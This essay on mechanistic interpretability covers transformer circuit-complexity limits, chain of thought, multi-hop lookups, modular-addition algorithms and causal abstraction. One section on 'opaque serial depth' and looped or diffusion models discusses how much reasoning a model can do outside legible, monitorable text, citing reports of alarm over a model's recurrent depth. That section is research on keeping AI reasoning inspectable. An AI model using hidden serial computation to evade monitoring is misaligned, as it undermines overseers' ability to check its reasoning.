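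The constant-depth threshold circuits that simulate transformers are also uniform, which means that one program, using very little memory, can write out the circuit for any input length. Without uniformity the result would be hard to interpret, because a separate circuit for each length could have the answers to undecidable problems built into it. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) extended an earlier non-uniform result to uniform circuits for an idealised kind of attention. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) shows that transformers can still compute only what such circuits can, even with far more precision than any practical network uses. This limit arises because transformers process all their tokens in parallel, which makes them quick to train but leaves few sequential steps.

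To show that a transformer can't solve a problem, one also has to show that the problem lies outside TC0. For most of the problems on Merrill and Sabharwal's list, nobody has done that.

| Problem | What has to be true for TC0 to exclude it |
|---|---|
| Whether a path joins two points in a network of links | TC0 is smaller than L (problems solvable with logarithmic memory) |
| Whether a given context-free grammar generates a given sentence | TC0 is smaller than P (problems solvable in polynomial time) |
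| Whether a logical formula can be made true | TC0 is smaller than NP (problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time) |
| Planning in its general form | Nothing further |

Planning is an exception because it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Uniform TC0 circuits can be simulated with only logarithmic memory, and mathematicians proved in the 1960s that polynomial memory solves strictly more problems than logarithmic memory does. The other three conditions are conjectures. Complexity theorists widely believe them, but they haven't even proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuits can get slowly deeper as the input gets longer. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science that an OpenAI model produced by October 2026, but none appears from its title to include such a separation.

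The gap affects concrete tasks too. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies the task of inferring which concepts a student has mastered when prerequisites have prerequisites of their own. It is still unknown whether TC0 circuits in general can do this for deep hierarchies.

Merrill and Sabharwal also stress that their theorem concerns exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs. It doesn't rule out a transformer that solves every instance of a hard problem up to some fixed length. Someone studying how a particular model handles a 500-word puzzle would learn more from counting its layers than from the theorem.

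### Writing out the steps

What the limit rules out depends on how researchers define the phenomenon. The theorem covers a single pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their formal setup excludes models that read their own earlier output. A language model does this when it writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought.

In the lamp problem, a model could write "odd" or "even" after each lamp. Each new pass would start again at the first layer with the last written result in its input, so it would only have to combine that result with one more lamp. After 1,000 passes, the model would have done the 1,000 flips that it couldn't do in one. The switch-flipping account is therefore possible if the model writes out its steps, though not if it answers immediately. The written text would then be part of the mechanism, much as neighbouring cells are part of the mechanism behind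 a starburst dendrite's response. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit of $T$ gates if it writes $T$ steps.

The extra tokens help in this way only if they carry results. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) examines blank tokens, which only give the network more positions to work in. With enough blank tokens and numbers of logarithmic precision, transformers can compute everything in TC0, but by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem they can't compute anything outside it. Blank tokens let the network do more computations in parallel, but each new position still has the same number of layers.

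Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a network's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as written text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, proposes a version that people can determine before training from the architecture, the training recipe and how the model will be used. Across models with public weights, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, estimate that current frontier models have around 100 layers, roughly as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier.

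Vegesna and Dahal also note that many of those layers may contribute very little. They decode a prediction from the residual stream after each layer and look for where it settles close to the final prediction. The programmed architecture limits how many layers a network can use, and how many it does use is part of its learned organisation.

The ceiling is less simple in some newer designs, such as looped transformers, which send activations through the same layers several times. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI built part of its Astra model this way. According to Lü (2026), in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If a network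 always makes the same number of loops, one can still count its steps, but the count no longer equals the number of distinct layers.

A network's opaque depth can depend on whether people can interpret its intermediate states. A diffusion language model drafts many tokens together and revises them over repeated rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on such a model's opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the states between rounds are uninterpretable, and 1.1 times if they are interpretable. The network can carry out the same long computations in either case, but someone reading the drafts could follow more of them if the states are interpretable.

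### When the first answer arrives too late

An account can have few enough steps for a network and still need them in an order that the network can't provide. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model could first look up the performer, John Lennon, and then look up his spouse, Yoko Ono. Any modern language model has enough layers for two lookups. But the second works only if the layers that hold facts about Lennon come after the layer at which "Lennon" becomes available. If the fact about his marriage is in layer 10 and his name becomes available in layer 15, the second lookup fails, because a forward pass can't return to an earlier layer. Training determines which layers hold which facts, so only experiments on the trained network can show whether this happens.

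In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) looked for the two lookups using Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal state into another prompt designed to make the model describe what it represents. They found evidence of a pathway in three stages. In early layers, the state at the word "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon. In middle layers, information moves from there to the last word of the prompt. In later layers, the state at the last word comes to represent Yoko Ono.

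They then applied what they call back-patching to questions the model had got wrong, copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one. This let the information pass through layers it had missed. With the best choice of layers, it corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

The figure overstates how often lateness was the cause. In a model with 32 layers, there are 496 ways to pair a later layer with an earlier one, and a question counts as fixed if any pair works, so some corrections may be luck. Even a genuine correction shows only that the model does better when it can process a state again, which we would expect whether the first answer came late or was merely weak.

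*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) defends the second reading. It reports that the final answer can become readable from the model's states before the intermediate one, the reverse of the order expected from a sequence of lookups. It proposes that early layers recall many related people and things at once, with varying strength, and that later layers select an answer from them. On this view, back-patching works because it strengthens the recall of "Yoko Ono" in the early layers.

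The inversion counts against the strict two-lookup account, but not decisively. The method may fail to read "John Lennon" from a state that later layers can still use, and an early "Yoko Ono" may come from a memorised association between the song and both people. The late-arrival account easily explains why writing out intermediate steps helps, although the paper argues that accounts based on the order of layers have difficulty doing so. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is available to the first layer of the next pass.

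*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Boshi Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests the role of layer order more directly, using small transformers trained from scratch on made-up facts. Some of these facts also appeared in combination during training. The networks learned to combine facts of that kind, but failed on facts that had appeared only singly. The researchers traced the failure to the later layers. Training had never required the single facts as a second step, so nothing had pushed the later layers to store them. Generalisation to these facts improved when layers shared their weights, because a fact stored once was then available throughout the network. In a looped transformer, the late arrival of "Lennon" might matter much less, since the layers that hold the second fact run again.

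Large language models probably combine the two routes. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches Austin both through Texas and directly from Dallas. When the order of layers blocks the first route, an explanation of the model's answer has to be based on a direct association or broad recall, and it should then predict worse performance on unusual combinations of facts.

### Two ways to add on a circle

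Some of the clearest work on learned organisation concerns very small networks that add numbers modulo $p$, which means keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. A clock face does this with $p = 12$, so nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. It had placed the numbers around circles. On each circle, the number $a$ has the angle

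$$\theta_a = \frac{2\pi k a}{p},$$

where $k$ is a whole number that training settles on. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, but the network stores only the coordinates $\cos\theta_a$ and $\sin\theta_a$. It can get the coordinates of the sum by multiplying:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

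The network gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. If there are several circles, the network adds up each answer's scores across them.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and described a rival. The pizza algorithm starts by adding the two points' coordinates:

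$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b\\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The result points along half the angle the network needs, or directly opposite if the factor in front is negative. Doubling the angle gives the right answer in both cases, because half a turn doubled is a full turn. The score for $c$ is then proportional to

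$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

On a clock face with $k = 1$, the numbers 5 and 9 are at 150 and 270 degrees. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the angle of 2. The pizza algorithm adds the coordinates of the two points, which gives a point at 210 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 420. But 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their coordinates add to zero, and so do those of 1 and 7. The first pair should give 0 and the second 8, but both pairs have the same sum. A network that uses the pizza algorithm therefore needs several circles with different values of $k$, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

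Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. They left attention normal in some networks and fixed it in others so that both inputs always received equal weight. Both kinds of network answered every question correctly but differed on two measurements.

The first measurement uses gradients, which record how much a score changes when one of the input points moves slightly. If the score depends only on the sum of the two points, moving either one has the same effect, and the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 1. For the clock, differentiating the score gives the gradients

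$$\bigl(\cos(\theta_c-\theta_b),\ \sin(\theta_c-\theta_b)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \bigl(\cos(\theta_c-\theta_a),\ \sin(\theta_c-\theta_a)\bigr),$$

whose similarity is $\cos(\theta_a - \theta_b)$. Over all pairs of numbers, this averages zero. Zhong and colleagues measured about 0.99 in a network with equal attention and 0.33 in one with normal attention. The first value fits the pizza and excludes the clock. The second excludes a pure pizza, but it is also well above zero, so the textbook clock doesn't describe that network exactly either.

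The second measurement is the score of the right answer. With the clock algorithm, this score should be the same whatever the distance between $a$ and $b$, while with the pizza algorithm it should shrink as they approach opposite sides of the circle. Distance explained most of the variation in scores in the network with equal attention and much less in the other. The scores are part of the output, so the two networks' outputs differ even though their answers are the same.

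The programmed architecture had a strong influence here without deciding the matter. Equal attention prevents the attention heads from multiplying the inputs, so any product has to come from the MLP, which mostly receives a sum. Yet a product can be recovered from a sum:

$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)^2 - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)^2 = \cos 2\theta_a + \cos 2\theta_b + 2\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)$$

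A network that also stored the doubled angles could subtract the first two terms on the right and get the clock's answer at full strength, even for opposite numbers. So a network with equal attention could in principle still produce the clock's output, and equal attention excludes only one way of computing it. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in settings or starting weights could produce either algorithm in networks with normal attention, and that some of these networks ran several imperfect versions in parallel.

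*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that there are not two algorithms, because networks with equal and with normal attention represent the task in geometrically equivalent ways and use the same algorithm. The disagreement is partly about level of detail, since the clock and the pizza both place numbers on circles and end with a score that peaks at $a + b$. The difference in gradients still matters for predicting what happens when a researcher moves one of the input points.

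Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first specifying what it is. They make variants of each network that keep its algorithm by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. Then they check whether a network's internal states are more like those of its own variants than like those of the other network. If there is no clear difference, the two networks get a high score for using the same algorithm.

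They calibrated this on transformers they had written by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sort the list first, and two count duplicates. All the networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged 0.01. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 models and Pythia models each scored high within their own family (0.73 and 0.92) but only 0.13 across families. The low score across families agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two, but it is weaker evidence than the calibration because the families also differ in their training data and design, either of which could make their internal states less alike.

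### How much this excludes in a large model

These examples may not carry over to large models. A one-layer network can implement few alternative algorithms, but a model with 100 layers can implement almost any algorithm that people are likely to propose. If an account has three steps that must happen in different layers, they can be placed in 220 ways in 12 layers and 161,700 ways in 100. A wide enough network can also compute any function on a finite set of inputs. For example, addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so a network could store the answers in a table.

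All of this is true of functions, but claims about what a network "uses" are about algorithms. A lookup table, the clock algorithm and the pizza algorithm give the same 3,481 answers but lead to different predictions about gradients, damage to one circle, and pairs missing from the training data. A network of fixed depth can give the right answer for 1,000 lamps, but it cannot flip a switch 1,000 times in a single pass, so its architecture rules out repeated flipping as the explanation, however many correct answers it gives.

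This reply is sound, but only for accounts that say what counts as a step. Someone who claims that a model "looks up the performer and then the spouse" can accommodate almost any result by letting one layer do both lookups, or by placing them wherever there is room. If the claim is that the performer's name is available by layer 8 and that layers 10 to 14 use it to find the spouse, finding that the name first appears in layer 15 would refute it. In large models, therefore, accounts are ruled out mostly by the learned organisation, which researchers have to establish separately for each network and often, as with the two routes to Austin, for each kind of question.

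## Matching an algorithm to a network, and whether only one match survives

Anyone who claims that a network uses a certain algorithm has to say which of the network's internal states correspond to which of the algorithm's steps. If researchers may choose any correspondence, they can match almost any network to almost any algorithm, so the bottom-up constraint excludes very little.

### Rocks, walls and automata

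Hilary Putnam, who had earlier proposed that mental states are functional states, raised this problem in 1988. He argued that on a simple view of computation, even a rock runs every program of a certain basic kind. A rock's physical state changes slightly from moment to moment, so over four seconds it might pass through states $r_1$ to $r_4$. If a program passes through the states A, B, A, B, and we define A as "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and B as "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock has run the program. John Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules would match the program's structure. If they were right, saying that a brain computes something would be true but uninformative.

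David Chalmers replied in 1996 that these matches are far too easy to find. The match with the rock covers only what happened, whereas a program also determines what would have happened in other states or with other inputs. The match also treats each of the program's states as having no internal structure. Chalmers therefore described computations as automata whose states are lists of components. To implement one, a physical system needs a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules require. A rock very probably has no parts that interact in the way a word processor requires.

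In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) think this reply is broadly right but leaves the causal match imprecise. They define the match using causal abstraction, a theory that interpretability researchers already use in experiments.

### Causal abstraction

Let $L$ be a low-level system such as a network and $H$ a high-level one such as an algorithm. An intervention $i$ on the network fixes some of its activations, and $\text{Run}(L_i)$ is the full set of values the network then takes. Two translations connect the levels: $\tau$ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention that $\omega$ covers,

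$$\tau\bigl(\text{Run}(L_i)\bigr) = \text{Run}\bigl(H_{\omega(i)}\bigr).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

This condition is quite weak. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, does specify this. It divides the network's units into non-overlapping groups, with one group for each variable and one for the units that correspond to no variable.

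Constructive abstraction is often too strict for trained networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives an example in which two units store two yes-or-no values along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Neither unit holds either value by itself, but rotating the axes back separates the values perfectly. Researchers call a function that redescribes the activations in this way an alignment map. On Geiger and colleagues' definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network as redescribed by some permitted map, but it is hard to decide which maps to permit.

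### Three equality gates in a small network

Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the same relation holds within each pair. The answer is yes if the shapes match and the faces match, or if the shapes differ and the faces differ.

The variables $A_1$ to $A_4$ represent the four items, and each is 0 or 1. An obvious algorithm uses three equality gates. The first sets $B_1$ to 1 if $A_1 = A_2$ and to 0 otherwise, the second sets $B_2$ in the same way from $A_3$ and $A_4$, and the third answers yes ($C = 1$) if $B_1 = B_2$.

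Their network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The units in the first hidden layer compute

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3),$$

where ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. Write $p$ for $h_1 + h_2$, which is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they differ, and $q$ for $h_3 + h_4$, which does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer and the output are then

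$$g_1 = \text{ReLU}(p - q), \quad g_2 = \text{ReLU}(q - p), \quad g_3 = p, \quad g_4 = q,$$

$$y = \text{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4).$$

An output of zero means yes and a positive output means no. If both pairs match, every term is zero. If both differ, the sum is $-1.98$, which ReLU turns into zero. If only one pair differs, the output is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$.

To match the algorithm to the network, let $B_1$ correspond to the units $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, with $B_1 = 1$ when the two units are equal, and let $B_2$ correspond to $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way. An interchange intervention can test the match for $B_1$. The base input is $(0,0,1,0)$, whose first two values are equal and last two differ. The source input is $(1,0,0,0)$, whose first two values differ.

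| | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Base input | $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$, so no | $h = (0,0,1,0)$ and $y = 0.01$, so no |
| Value copied from the source | $B_1 = 0$ | $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$ |
| Base input after the swap | $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 0$, so yes | $h = (1,0,1,0)$ and $y = 0$, so yes |

The first two inputs still match, but the network now gives the answer it would give if they differed, as the algorithm predicts.

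Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the two agree. If $X$ is the set of inputs, $b$ the base and $s$ the source,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b \in X} \sum_{s \in X} \bigl[\text{algorithm's output after the swap} = \text{network's output after the swap}\bigr],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 if they are not. Here there are 16 inputs and so 256 swaps, and all of them agree. If someone proposed that $h_1$ alone held $B_1$, only 176 of the 256 would agree, or 69%, because $h_1$ stays at zero when the second item of a pair is the larger. The measure can therefore show that a variable has been put in the wrong place. Large networks have too many inputs for a full count, so researchers test a sample.

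### When the match needs a translation

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, so researchers must search for an alignment map. In distributed alignment search, they choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many coordinates to give each variable. They then rotate the layer's activations, swap the chosen coordinates between pairs of inputs, and compare the network's outputs with the algorithm's. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the two agree as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. When Atticus Geiger and others applied this to a network that had learned the equality task, they found no groups of units that matched the three-gate algorithm, but they found a rotation whose coordinates did.

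A rotation is a mild redescription. Geiger and colleagues' second circuit shows what a stranger one can do. This circuit also has two internal variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair match, while $D_2$ works out the final answer from all four inputs in one step. The output simply copies $D_2$, so $D_1$ has no effect on it. Yet the circuit translates perfectly into the three-gate algorithm:

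$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_1 = D_2\\ 0 & \text{if } D_1 \neq D_2.\end{cases}$$

Anyone who knows whether the first pair match, and whether the two relations are the same, can work out whether the second pair match.

The interventions are much less natural. In the three-gate circuit, setting $B_1$ to 0 is a single change. Imitating it in the one-step circuit requires both setting $D_1$ to 0 and replacing the rule for $D_2$ with one that outputs 1 when $A_3$ and $A_4$ differ. Setting only $D_1$ to 0 would leave the answer unchanged.

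Geiger and colleagues accept that the one-step circuit implements the three-gate algorithm if the class of permitted maps is wide enough. They expect many people to disagree, and suggest that the disagreement is really about whether the algorithm is a good explanation. A more direct objection is that nothing in the one-step circuit compares the second pair separately before the intervention. The experimenter adds that comparison by replacing the rule, so the match is partly a result of the experimenter's own work.

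### Any algorithm in any network

With unrestricted alignment maps, the old worry about rocks returns almost in full. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some map will match any algorithm for a task to any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as finite strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
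3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a map can recover the whole input from any layer, and so compute whatever value the algorithm would have computed. The third means that, after a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. A complicated enough map can therefore do all the computing.

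Under the fourth assumption, the number of layers can still rule out algorithms. But the theorem implies that a network's learned organisation rules out almost none of the algorithms it was supposed to exclude. Two networks with the same architecture and the same outputs would implement exactly the same algorithms, even if training had organised them differently inside.

The theorem only proves that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps, using small reversible neural networks. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order when they are repeated. Interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the fifth assumption,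 and whatever skill the experiment detected must have come mostly from the map.

On the equality task, one algorithm was harder to match. Its only internal variable was a copy of the first item, and its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their reversible networks were too small to find the match.

The results over the course of training are more encouraging. The largest model began to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later, and linear maps came close only when training was complete. The complexity of the map needed for a match therefore does seem to carry information about the network. If a random network requires an eight-layer map and a trained one requires only a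 rotation, that is evidence that training gave the network some relevant structure.

Sutter and colleagues don't know how to turn this into a rule. Linear maps may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, while non-linear maps can match almost any algorithm to a network. Earlier researchers had the same problem with probes, and never agreed on how complex a probe should be allowed to be.

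### Restricting the maps to linear ones

In practice, most researchers permit only linear maps, and usually only rotations. Geiger and colleagues note that small recurrent networks can store sequences non-linearly, but that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable this way. A linear map is also too simple to perform much of the algorithm itself. The restriction may miss a few variables, but that is acceptable because it excludes the maps that work on random networks.

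It doesn't exclude every spurious match, however. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, begin with an ordinary English model that matches verbs to their subjects, and imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. Nothing later in the model reads this neuron. Suppose it has the value $-2$ for "man" and $2$ for "woman", and that another direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive ones giving "are". Both subjects are singular, so the states, written as (gender, number), are

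$$\text{man} = (-2, -1), \qquad \text{woman} = (2, -1).$$

We can now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and swap only the coordinate along the diagonal. The two states differ by $(4, 0)$, whose component along the diagonal is $(2, 2)$, so the swap moves "man" to $(0, 1)$ and the model outputs "are". The rotation has combined a neuron that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output, so the intervention wrongly suggests that the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects. *Parasite Features* names this kind of combination.

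The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always do this if two directions of these kinds exist and the groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. The researchers also found the gender effect in Pythia 1B, using rotations followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect but did not align the variables consistently.

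Nobody would have proposed that English verbs agree with gender, so that case is harmless. The paper's other main case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. In two-digit addition, a model might compute a variable that says whether to carry a 1. If researchers copy this variable's value from "18 and 11" into "27 and 64", the answer should drop from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that worked well.

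The researchers then removed the two dimensions the map had used. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 require a carry, so losing a carry variable that the model relied on should have done far more damage. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide part of the damage. Even so, the model probably doesn't use this variable to add, which fits the evidence from other models that add without an explicit carrying step.

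The spurious matches also differed in their geometry. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects lined up with the direction that changed the verb, but in both spurious cases the two directions were perpendicular. Perpendicular directions alone don't show that a match is spurious, since a later layer might read a variable from one direction and write its effect along another, but researchers can use them to identify matches that need closer study.

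### Tiny networks with thousands of explanations

Rival explanations can also arise without flexible maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, allowed no rotations and still found too many explanations. They trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. The main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They wanted to know which sequence of logic gates the network uses, and where.

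Méloux and colleagues tested two ways of searching. In the first, "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then work out what its parts do. The team ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network and found 85 that made no mistakes. For each of these, they listed every way of assigning logic gates to neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such interpretations, about 536 per circuit.

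In "what-then-where", researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for this network and looked for groups of neurons with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, so by the field's own standards neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what, and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. These figures leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because this left less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

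These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a second XOR network. In some, a certain neuron computes "P or Q", and in others just "P", where P is "not both inputs are 1" and Q is "neither input is 1". Whenever Q is true, P is also true, so the two descriptions agree on every input the network can receive. If we count interpretations as the same when they assign each neuron the same function of the original inputs, the 24 reduce to six.

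Even these six arise partly from describing neurons as logic gates. The list implies that each first-layer neuron has three levels of activity, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. A logic gate has only two values, so an interpreter has to group the middle level with either the highest or the lowest. One grouping gives "neither is 1" and the other gives "not both are 1". An interpreter who could describe the neuron as counting the 1s wouldn't have to choose between them.

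The what-then-where results also contain duplicates. For the second network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR and found perfect matches for four. Two of the four, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same condition worded differently, and their matches use the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged.

Some interpretations do conflict. In the circuit with 24 interpretations, two second-layer neurons feed the output unit. On one interpretation, the first neuron holds the opposite of the XOR, and the output unit reverses it and doesn't use the second neuron. On another, the second neuron holds the XOR itself, and the output unit copies it and doesn't use the first. Changing only the first neuron should therefore alter the answer under the first interpretation but not the second. The search didn't distinguish the two because it compared activations only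 on ordinary inputs.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity will be enough to choose among the surviving explanations. Several of their circuits were about equally sparse, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it used one more neuron.

The meaning of "simplest" is also unclear. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the number of things an explanation involves, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, a lookup table for addition modulo 59 is a single thing, while the clock algorithm involves circles, angles and products. But the table has 3,481 entries, so its description is much longer.

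The most useful rule for matching algorithms to networks is probably to count the alignment map as part of the explanation. If a three-gate algorithm fits a network only through an eight-layer map, most of the explanation is in the map. The rule also counts against matching a program to Putnam's rock, because that map is a list as long as the program's run. It doesn't exclude parasite features, because their maps are nearly as simple as the ones researchers normally use.

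Gauderis and colleagues prefer short explanations, but they require an explanation to do more than reproduce the network's outputs. Someone who has only the explanation must also be able to reconstruct what each explained component does, to within a set tolerance. This requirement would count against a map that matches the outputs by misdescribing the components. But there is no neutral way to set the tolerance, and a stricter one will usually favour a longer explanation.

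The simplest algorithm also isn't guaranteed to be the one the network uses, because training doesn't have to find the simplest solution. The evidence on arithmetic suggests that it often doesn't. A researcher who always chose the simplest algorithm consistent with the evidence would probably have concluded that these models carry digits when they add.

### New inputs and further tests

Geiger and colleagues place most weight on generalisation, because people rarely want to explain only a fixed list of answers and usually want to know what a system will do next. Suppose a child solves the equality task by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. If the child can also tell up from down, they should manage a version with shapes and arrows. A match that holds only for the original shapes and faces would give no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues,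 who used linear maps to locate variables in language models, then used those variables to predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

Requiring a map to work on new inputs excludes some bad maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear maps for the indirect-object task on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. A map that had located a variable for the order of the names should have worked with any names.

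But generalisation alone isn't enough to show that a match is right. The parasite features also worked on held-out sentences and sums, because new inputs of the same kind have the same geometry. The XOR networks have only four basic inputs, apart from a little random noise, so there is hardly anything new to test them on. Generalisation is a better test when the new inputs break a connection that the map might depend on, as the change of names did.

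Combining different kinds of tests works better. To guard against contrived maps, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends assigning each variable its own units, penalising maps that hide causal influence, and intervening on several variables at once. It warns that these precautions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

The examples above show how each can help. Requiring separate units rules out the one-step circuit as an implementation of the three-gate algorithm, since fixing $D_1$ alone doesn't change the answer. Intervening on two neurons at once could distinguish "P or Q" from "P". An experimenter could copy one neuron's activation from a run where both inputs are 1, which makes P false, and the other's from a run where neither is, which makes Q true. The two descriptions then predict different values. But this combination never occurs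 in normal use, so the result would show how the neuron behaves outside its usual range, which may not matter to someone who cares only about ordinary inputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a criterion from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks good explanations are hard to vary. Roughly, an explanation passes if no small change would improve its fit by more than the change adds to its complexity. They illustrate the need for such criteria with two groups that studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

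### Doing without uniqueness

Perhaps researchers shouldn't expect only one match to survive. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept more than one explanation of it.

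This is fine when the explanations predict the same results for everything the engineer might do, but riskier when they predict the same results only for what has been tried so far. Someone who believed in the carry variable in Llama could use it to change answers and still be badly wrong about what happens when it is removed.

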